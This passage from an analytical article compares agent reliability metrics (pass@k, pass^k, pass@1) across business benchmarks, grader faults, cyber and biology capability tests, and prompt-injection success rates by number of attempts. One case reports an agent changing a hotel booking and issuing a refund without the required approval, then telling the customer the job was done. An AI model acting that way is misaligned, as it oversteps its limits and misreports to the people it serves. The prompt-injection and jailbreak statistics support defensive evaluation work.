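Some of the concentration comes from differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of attempts in the shop and 8% at the car insurer. Kimi-K3 passed 82% in the shop, the highest rate of any model there, but only 41% at the bank's IT desk. A company that wants an agent for one kind of task would learn more from the score for that kind than from the average.

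### Failures that look finished

A retry depends on someone noticing that the first attempt failed, and the agent's final message often doesn't show that it did. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examines 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a closing message and no open question. In 81%, it had also made at least one change to the records. In 67%, the last tool it used had reported no error either.

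The same counts show that a normal ending is weak evidence of success. The 12 models succeeded in 41,827 of 121,680 attempts, or 34%. Even if every successful attempt ended normally, only 38% of the attempts that ended normally would be successes. Also requiring a change to the records and no error from the last tool would raise this to at most 44%. The share would be higher for the best models, as several of the 12 are weak, but a selector that relied on these signs would do little better than picking at random.

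In a case from *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026), a traveler asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only after a manager approves it. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveler that everything was done. A customer might welcome this result, and the failure would not have been apparent from the conversation or from anything the traveler said.

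Across the 12 models, the grader found extra changes to the records in 43% of failed attempts and missing changes in 25%, and an attempt could have both. This conflicts with another of Toloka's claims, that agents err toward inaction when they are wrong, though the claim may hold for the leading models it describes.

The full record of an attempt contains more clues than its ending. In about 80% of failures, averaged over 14 models, the agent had met a tool error, a refused action or an unsuccessful search and had not recovered from it. This doesn't show that these problems caused the failures, because the researchers gave each failed attempt only one label and checked for unrecovered problems first. Tool errors are also common. Claude Opus 5 met an average of 1.7 per attempt, successes included, so a monitor that stopped the agent at every error would end many attempts that were going well.

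### Whether newer agents are more consistent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, concludes that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail or changed the format of the data.

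The study uses twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness covers how much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

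Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools but were often sensitive to rewording. Their confidence matched their average success rate better than before, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. They tended to choose the same types of action in each attempt, but in a different order.

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

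(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The formula rewards predictability whatever the level of success, and this complicates the finding that newer models have improved little. A model that progresses from never solving a task to solving it in three attempts out of five has become more useful, but its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Progress on hard tasks can therefore hide progress on easier ones. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it never falls when p rises.

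The overall reliability score also averages in measures that matter little to someone who only wants the task done, such as whether two successful attempts took the same steps. The researchers acknowledge that some users may want to leave these out. An earlier preprint of the study contained an error in the outcome consistency calculation, so figures quoted from it need checking.

*SWE Atlas* also found that agents succeed on every attempt at a task much less often than they succeed on average. Its agents made three attempts at each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganizing code. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the success rate fell by more than half, from 31.6% to 14.4%. If all tasks had been equally hard, GPT-5.4's pass^3 would have been 8%, so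 failures were concentrated on certain tasks here too.

A better harness can raise pass@1 without making an agent more consistent. GPT-5.4's pass@1 was 38.0% in a minimal harness, 5.5 points lower than in Codex, but its pass^3 of 28.9% was almost the same as in Codex. Codex seems to have helped mainly on tasks that the model solved some of the time. However, Claude Opus 4.7 gained about equally on both measures from its own harness. With three attempts per task, these differences are partly noise.

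The studies disagree about whether stronger models are more consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that they are, because Devstral-2 in nano-agent had smaller gaps between pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 than the weaker DeepSWE-preview. This evidence is weak, because the same Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym had the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 of all 12 configurations (24.9 points), so its consistency depended on the harness as much as on the model. The Princeton researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

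ThinkingBox-Bench includes newer models than the Princeton study, and two of them are much more consistent than their predecessors. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5, pass@1 doubled and the number of tasks passed 20 times rose from 70 to 241. Among OpenAI's models, that number was 44 for GPT-5.2, 128 for GPT-5.4, 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 231 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra nearly tripled Sol's count despite a slightly lower pass@1. The claim that consistency barely improves may therefore be out of date, at least for structured business tasks. These results may not carry over to open-ended work, since Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's summary, warns that an agent can be reliable on one type of task and not on another.

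Developers can also train for consistency directly. Jaloza reports that reinforcement learning on similar tasks outside the benchmark raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B passed in all 20 attempts from 38 to 107, and raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. In the hotel example, the trained model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts. The training used the same simulated environment as the test, which probably made the improvement larger than it would be elsewhere.

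### Simulated users and faulty graders

Evaluation faults affect pass^k much more than pass@1. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but faults in the evaluation spoil 1% of its attempts at random. Its pass@1 is 99%, but its pass^20 is 82%. If the faults spoil 3% of attempts, pass^20 falls to 54%, while pass@20 stays at almost 100%.

On ThinkingBox-Bench, faults can come from GPT-5.4-mini, the model that plays the user, which sometimes invents facts despite instructions not to. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 check 19,390 of its replies for contradictions and for unsupported claims that could change what the agent should do. The two models flagged 6.3% of them. Two people reviewed a sample of 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies, and agreed with the models on all the unflagged replies but only about half of the flagged ones. The true rate is probably nearer 3%, if the other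 unflagged replies are as sound as those in the sample.

The rate varied greatly by agent, from 0.4% with Qwen3.6-27B and 1.7% with Claude Opus 5 to 10.4% with GPT-5.4 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Agents that ask for details the simulated user doesn't have may prompt it to invent them. No human checked the rates for individual agents, and an invented detail doesn't always spoil an attempt, but the simulated users may cause some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency.

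The benchmark also counts errors in the connection to a model as failed attempts. In the audit, 63 of the 9,157 conversations (0.7%) ended in a technical error. If such errors occurred at random, they would lower a perfect agent's pass^20 by about 13 points.

In other ways, the simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones, because they stay patient, never change their minds and don't misremember their own details. They also word their replies differently on each attempt, so the results of the 20 attempts at a task depend on how well the agent handles small variations as well as on its own randomness.

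Changes in how researchers run or score a benchmark can affect results more than chance does. Microsoft's August post reports a pass@1 of 37.9% and a pass@20 of 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the later paper reports 32.1% and 56.2%. With 10,140 attempts at the same tasks, chance would rarely move pass@1 by more than one percentage point. The number of tasks that the model passed 20 times stayed at 70, so the change affected only tasks that it passed less reliably.

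Unlike random faults, a wrong answer key makes the grader fail every correct attempt at a task. This lowers pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together and makes the agent look consistently incapable. The Princeton researchers left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Accuracy generally rose, and the agents' confidence matched their results better because confident, correct answers were no longer being marked wrong on the faulty tasks. Consistency didn't reliably improve. This would be expected if agents had mostly failed the faulty tasks every time, because outcome consistency gives full marks to a task that an agent fails all five times.

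Newer benchmarks have such errors too. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, 2026) reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE flagged 22 flawed tasks. On ThinkingBox-Bench, Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so at most 31 could be impossible to pass. However, a wrong answer key could still let an agent pass occasionally by making a mistake, and the benchmark accepts only one final state for each task.

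A model used as a judge can itself be inconsistent. In *SWE Atlas*, an answer to a question about a codebase has to meet 10.5 criteria on average, and the judge must accept every one. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer would fail about 10% of the time. An agent that gave three perfect answers would pass all three only 73% of the time, so grading errors alone would lower its pass^3. Grading the same answer several times would separate the judge's variation from the agent's.

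## Safety tests that count any success in many attempts

In a test of dangerous abilities, success is the bad outcome, so pass@k gives a cautious estimate of the risk, while pass^k can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model's pass@1 for breaking into a test network is 5%. Its pass^5 is practically zero, and both scores make it look fairly harmless, but its pass@30 is 79%. Someone who wants to misuse the model can make 30 attempts and ignore the failures, so a safety report that gave only the 5% would understate the risk.

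Retries can be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. If a weaker model succeeded in one run out of 20 at the same price per run, each success would cost about $1,000 on average.

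### Attempt counts in tests of dangerous abilities

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared how seven AI companies tested their models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported pass@30 for cybersecurity challenges and pass@5 for a long-form virology test. OpenAI reported pass@12 for cybersecurity challenges. The institute found no mention of parallel attempts from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

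Pass@12 and pass@30 scores are not directly comparable. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would score 46% on pass@12 and 79% on pass@30.

OpenAI often reported pass@1 for tests of whether a model could help improve AI itself. This may underestimate the risk, since a company automating its own research could run a task many times and keep the best result. For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI used a majority vote over 32 answers. Pass@32 would be useless there because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 32 tries 99.99% of the time.

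Developers publish such results in system cards, documents that report tests of a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes pass@k for Cybench, a set of challenges in which the solver must find hidden text by breaking deliberately insecure software. Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of 37 challenges within 30 trials. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known software flaws, Anthropic reported results for one trial and for 30. The 30-trial test cost an average of $1.53 per trial. Anthropic also gave a "pass@120", which combines 30 trials from each of four Claude models. This figure indicates what someone with access to all four models could achieve, not what Sonnet 4.5 would do in 120 trials.

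Anthropic concluded that multiple trials, better software around the model and higher token limits might together reveal considerable cyber ability that existing tests missed. However, the chance that a model would find a flaw other than the one described in at least one of 30 trials fell from one generation to the next. Anthropic attributes this to newer models being better at finding the flaw they were asked for. Pass@k on one measure of danger can therefore fall even as models become more capable.

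By 2026 Cybench was too easy for Claude models. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, lists pass@1 scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic still ran 10 to 30 trials per challenge, but it averaged the results instead of counting a challenge as solved if any trial succeeded. Averaging can't understate the danger when pass@1 is already 100%. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists five other cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic used four of those five in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

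OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which supplies known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, along with their patches and debugging tools. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the score combines the abilities Astra demonstrated across five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed with the assigned flaw but succeeded by using another it recalled.

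GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a better than even chance of failing 12 attempts in a row. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row. Even a tester who cares only about pass@1 therefore needs many attempts to rule out a small risk.

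### Prompt injection by number of attempts

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Developers report either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second figure is the attacker's pass@k.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's success rate, rather than the attacker's, in a related test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give help it should refuse. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This rate is the model's pass^n, and it equals 100% minus the attacker's pass@n.

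If each attack has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once 63% of the time. As with ordinary tasks, this figure is lower if some scenarios are more vulnerable than others and the success rate per attempt still averages 1%. It falls to 1% if the attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest.

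Published curves fall between these extremes. In the next table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The last column is again the upper bound for independent attempts.

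| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Success within k attempts | Expected if scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% (k = 10) | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% (k = 100) | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (k = 200) | almost 100% |

Opus 4.5 is close to the bound at ten attempts but far below it at 100, probably because near-impossible scenarios slow the rise, as they do on ordinary benchmarks. Real curves can also exceed the bound, since an attacker can learn from each failure. The attackers in OpenAI's jailbreak test, for example, adjust their approach based on the model's answers.

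The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding environment, but in computer use, safeguards lowered the rate of at least one success in 200 attempts only to 57.1%. A single prompt injection figure covering both settings would hide this difference.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports that 1,810 Gray Swan attacks had a success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

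People who repeat these figures can easily leave out the number of attempts. The German consultancy ctsd (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, writes that Astra fails in 8.5% of the scenarios tested and doesn't mention the 15 attempts. A reader would naturally take 8.5% as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the average chance per attempt could be from 0.6% to 8.5%, and it reaches 8.5% only if every attempt succeeds in those 8.5% of scenarios. The same article gives 4.8% for Opus 5, more than twice the figure The Decoder reports, so the two figures probably come from different attacks or settings.

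Per-attempt rates can mislead in the other direction. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's 15-attempt measure. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratios needn't agree. But an attack that works 0.21% of the time would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

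Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. If these were 129 independent single attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Zero successes over more attempts per scenario would be stronger evidence of a low rate.

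The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a broader objection about a test in which 6,000 attacks failed. He argues that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would also fail, and he advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage. By the same calculation, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.05%, but they would put no limit on the success rate of a better attack.

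An attacker can also try many victims once each, for example by hiding text on a popular web page that thousands of people's agents may read. The per-attempt rate then gives the expected number of victims. At 0.21%, that is about 210 in every 100,000 agents. Success within k attempts is more relevant to an attacker who keeps targeting one company.

### Attempts for usefulness and attempts for danger

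A developer makes its product look more useful and less dangerous if it allows many attempts when measuring usefulness but only one when measuring danger. The opposite choice is cautious. The next table compares the attempt counts that two developers used for the same model, including those for the coding scores on their launch pages.

| Model | Useful work | Dangerous cyber abilities | Prompt injection |
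|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | average of ten attempts, with a selected score listed separately | any success within up to 30 attempts | 1 and 10 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark; a single rate on Anthropic's own tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | one attempt on SRE-Bench, at the best effort setting | abilities pooled over five attempts on ExploitBench | 1, 10 and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark; an average per query on OpenAI's own test |

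Both developers were mostly cautious, except in their own prompt-injection tests. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards prevented 82.6% of attacks during computer use and 99.4% during general tool use, but gave no attempt count for either. If the second figure is a per-attempt rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. Putting that 99.4% beside the selected coding score of 82.0% would produce the flattering combination, although the same system card also gives the ten-attempt results.

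Developers can have ordinary reasons to report a single rate, since a fixed set of test cases is cheap to run and makes it easy to see whether a new model has become worse. Reporting practices have also changed quickly. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how attack success rose with more attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score in its GPT-5.5 card. Meta also did not show how success changed with more attempts, and Google had published no injection benchmark. By September, OpenAI was reporting rates at up to 15 attempts.

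Choosing the highest of several scores likewise inflates a measure of usefulness but makes a danger assessment more cautious. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes tests of six versions of the model from different stages of development. Anthropic gave the people deciding on the model's release the highest score any version achieved, and it did the same for Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 5, Anthropic says it generally bases the decision on the release candidate and on trends across earlier versions.

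Cyber results can show both risk and useful capability, because finding a flaw helps the people who repair software as well as those who attack it. Anthropic presented Sonnet 4.5's gains partly as good news for defenders, so its pass@30 score both warned of misuse and promoted the model. Pass@30 suits both purposes reasonably well here, since attackers and defenders can both retry and can often check whether a result works.

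### When pass@k overstates the danger

Pass@k reflects a misuser's chance of success only if the misuser can recognize the successful attempt. In a cyber challenge this is usually easy, because the program crashes or the hidden text appears. In biology, a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one to someone without training, and checking it may require slow laboratory work. A misuser who gets five answers to a virology question and picks one at random has only the pass@1 chance of being right, however high the pass@5 is.

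Anthropic now also tests biological risk with teams of experts using the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's November system card. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A novice would not be able to rely on a model with that weakness to select the best answer. Because the exercise tests the people and the model together, it partly measures whether users can find the good answers, whereas pass@5 counts any correct answer, even one that users could not identify.

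Failed attempts may also get a misuser blocked. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a block with probability b. The chance of ever succeeding, even with no other limit on attempts, is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If p is 1% and b is 10%, the probability is about 9%, compared with 63% for 100 uninterrupted attempts. If b is only 1%, the probability rises to 50%. Pass@100 is therefore a poor forecast for a closely monitored service, but not for one where failures are rarely detected.

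The Zero Energy test left out most such obstacles. The AI Security Institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts under those conditions, but a member of the public using the released version would face safeguards and possibly an alert defender.

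Removing the safeguards still makes sense when the aim is to measure ability, because safeguards can fail and blocked users can open new accounts. A person running a downloaded model on their own computers faces no account ban and is limited mainly by the cost of each attempt, the target's defenses and the ability to tell a success from a failure.

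## Which score fits an agent that gets one unsupervised try

Few of the agents in use by late 2025 acted alone for long. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 in that group who answered a question about autonomy, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five. TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents, quotes the 68% in its newsletter alongside the total of 306 practitioners, though only 60 answered that question. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 12 points, and the sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks.

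Many teams also limit the damage a mistake can do. One agent writes bug reports for engineers and can't change the running system. Another recommends repairs for an engineer to carry out. Others work in a sandbox and have to pass automatic checks before their changes reach the real system. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output. A benchmark attempt runs from start to finish without help, which many of these agents never do.

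Agents have since become more independent. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and the agents can handle some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judge the results and decide what to pursue. TinyFish cites Anthropic research showing that the longest 0.1% of agent turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone may still check the work at the end of a longer turn, but the agent has more time to do something irreversible before then.

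Such errors commonly involve money. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, lists wrong charges and refunds as the most frequent violation. These violations, like the unapproved hotel refund that Jaloza describes, happened in simulations, but a real company might not get the money back. Pan and colleagues describe an agent in actual use that helps doctors get insurance approval for treatment. Its developers learn of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals, when a second attempt is too late to prevent the harm.

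### Matching the score to the setting

| Setting | Score that fits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A developer chooses among several drafts | pass@k | The developer can recognize a correct draft |
| A product tests several attempts and applies one | selected score | The published score used the same selector and number of attempts |
| An agent acts once and nobody checks | pass@1 | The test tasks resemble the agent's real work |
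| An agent repeats the same job every day | the success rate on that job, or pass^k if a single failure spoils the whole series | The conditions of the test resemble those of the job |
| An agent does a chain of different jobs, each depending on the one before | the success rate of the whole chain | The test includes errors passed from one job to the next |

Pass@k suits the developer because a bad draft wastes only computing time and the developer's reading time. Code is one of the few kinds of work that can be checked quickly, with compilers and tests.

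Many deployments could suit a product that makes several attempts and selects one. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of 53 respondents could tolerate response times of minutes or longer, which leaves time for this. If the product can select an attempt before any email or refund goes out, the success rate of the selected attempts is the product's pass@1.

For a daily job, the right score depends on how the harm from failures adds up. An agent with a 98% chance of success each day has a 55% chance of getting through 30 days without a failure, and it fails 0.6 times a month on average. If the job is a backup and each missed day does a little harm, the average number of failures matters most. If one missing day invalidates the whole month's records, the chance of a month without failures matters more. Either way, the company needs the success rate on its own job, because a benchmark's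 pass^30 is an average over many different jobs.

An agent that succeeds at each job 95% of the time completes a chain of five dependent jobs with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. For a chain of 20, the probability falls to 36%. To complete the five-job chain 95% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99% on each job. If a reliable check after each job allows one independent retry before the next job starts, an agent that succeeds on 95% of tries completes the five-job chain 98.8% of the time.

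This multiplication applies to separate jobs, not to the steps within a single attempt, because pass@1 on a long task already includes the effect of every step, including mistakes that the agent noticed and corrected. TinyFish warns that the exponent has more effect in longer runs, which is true of a single step's success rate but not of pass@1.

### One try

When an agent makes one attempt at a task drawn at random from its real work, its chance of success is its average success probability across those tasks, which is the definition of pass@1. This is true whether the agent is consistent or erratic, and it doesn't require attempts to be independent, because there is only one.

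Pass@k is too generous for an agent that gets one try because it counts successes that would come only in later attempts. Several writers conclude that pass^k is the right score. El Filali and Bedar call it "the true measure of production readiness" for agents that work without a person in the loop, and TinyFish says it "captures what production actually feels like". Both give the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, which has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 34% chance of succeeding in all three.

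A customer with one request has a 70% chance of success, not the 97% given by pass@3 or the 34% given by pass^3. Nothing in that customer's situation determines k, yet the same agent's pass^k is 34% with k at 3, 6% with k at 8 and less than 0.1% with k at 20. The customer's chance stays at 70% throughout. If that is too low for the job, the company can require a higher pass@1.

TinyFish also applies the idea to a work shift, noting that an agent with a 90% success rate completes eight tasks in a row only 43% of the time. That calculation, (pass@1)^8, is correct if the shift's eight tasks are drawn independently, but a benchmark's pass^8 comes from repeating one task. For GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, (pass@1)^8 is far below pass^8. A manager would probably care more about how many of the eight customers the agent is expected to fail, which is about three for GPT-4o and can be calculated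 from pass@1 alone.

### The deployment's own tasks

The main weakness of a published pass@1 is that the benchmark's tasks may differ from the agent's real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents working without help completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A team that divided its work equally between those two kinds of task would see a success rate of 52%, while a team with nine checks for every coding task would see about 74%.

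High benchmark scores don't guarantee good results in a particular workplace either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, though two of them lead its index of general capability.

A company estimating pass@1 for its own work should usually use each attempt on a different task. A hundred tasks tried once give a more precise estimate than 20 tasks tried five times. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%, the company would need about 60 successes in a row on randomly chosen tasks.

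### The cost of a failure

Suppose a correct decision on a refund is worth $10 to a company and a wrong one costs $200. An agent that succeeds with probability p then earns, on average,

10p − 200(1 − p)

dollars per decision. This is positive only when p is above 200/210, or about 95%. In general, if a success gains G and a failure loses L, acting pays only when

p > L / (G + L)

Princeton University's tracker argues that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for automated work. By this formula, it is unacceptable if the loss from a failure is more than nine times the gain from a success. Losses that large are plausible for refunds but much less so for sorting newsletters.

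The formula compares acting with doing nothing. But if an employee would otherwise handle the request, at a cost of $6 and with 99% accuracy, the company earns $1.90 per decision without the agent. An agent that costs almost nothing to run would have to succeed 96% of the time to do better.

Human review lowers the success rate an agent needs, so an agent far too unreliable to act alone can still save money. Suppose a reviewer costs $2 per decision and catches every mistake before it takes effect, so that a failed attempt costs only the $2. The agent is then worth using if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If the reviewer misses one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to 73%. This helps explain why many of the teams surveyed by Pan and colleagues have an agent stop for a person after a few steps.

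Pass@1 also counts all failures equally, even though some do more harm than others. Suppose a company earns $10 each time an agent succeeds. One agent succeeds 96% of the time and makes a $200 mistake whenever it fails. Another succeeds 90% of the time, but in nine out of ten failures it passes the request to a person at no extra cost, and only in the tenth does it make a $200 mistake. The first agent earns an average of $1.60 per decision and the second earns $7, yet a company that chose by pass@1 would pick the first. To choose well, the company also needs the rate of harmful failures, which a benchmark that reports only passes and failures doesn't provide.

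### Withholding the tasks an agent fails

Consistency matters even for a single try because it can help the owner decide which tasks to give the agent. Agents A and B from the earlier example have the same pass@1, but agent A always fails the same four tasks out of ten. With a $10 gain per success and a $200 loss per failure, either agent would lose an average of $74 per task if it attempted everything. But an owner who knows which four tasks agent A fails can withhold them and earn $10 on each of the other six. Agent B has the same 60% chance on every task, so withholding particular tasks doesn't help.

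Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1 on ThinkingBox-Bench, but withholding from each model the tasks it failed 20 times would raise Astra's success rate to about 82% and Kimi-K3's to only about 61%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, withholding the ones it always failed would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%.

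METR makes six attempts at each task, which is too few to be sure that a task is safe to leave to the agent. An agent with an 80% chance of success would pass all six about a quarter of the time. An owner who needs 95% reliability would therefore have to test the agent again on the chosen tasks before letting it attempt them alone.

Withholding a task also depends on recognizing it before the agent starts. This is easiest if the same task keeps coming back, or if failures are concentrated in one kind of work, as with OpenAI's inference code. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide. Princeton University measures roughly how often an agent is more confident about a task it solves than about one it fails. Guessing would give 50%. The 15 agents scored from 54% to 75%, and the one with the highest accuracy (80%) scored lowest.

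Some deployed systems use a separate model for this purpose. Pan and colleagues describe teams in which a judge model scores each response and sends the doubtful ones to experts. The experts also check a random sample of the rest. This sample is important because a judge that makes the same error as the agent will not flag it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that users lose trust in an agent that approves a request in one run and denies it in another. Two customers with identical claims may also get different answers, which can be unfair even if the average success rate is acceptable.

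### Time horizons at different success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success on a single attempt, and the 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. These lengths are human working times, and agents usually finish several times faster.

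The two horizons correspond to different losses from failure. By the formula above, attempting a task with a 50% success rate breaks even if the loss from a failure equals the gain from a success. At 80%, it breaks even if the loss is four times the gain, and at 95%, 19 times.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column of the table below is calculated from those values. In METR's model, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles, so the first two horizons determine the third.

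| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon if the curve holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 7 minutes |

An owner who could accept failure half the time might give Claude Opus 4.6 a task that takes a person a day and a half. In the refund example, where failure costs 20 times what success is worth, the same model might suit only tasks that take a person about five minutes. The ranking of models can also change with the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon, although the confidence intervals for the 80% figures overlap so much that the order could be due to chance.

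The estimates are rough even at 50%. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to more than 60 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the central figure literally because the benchmark has few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the estimated human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the growth rate hardly changes.

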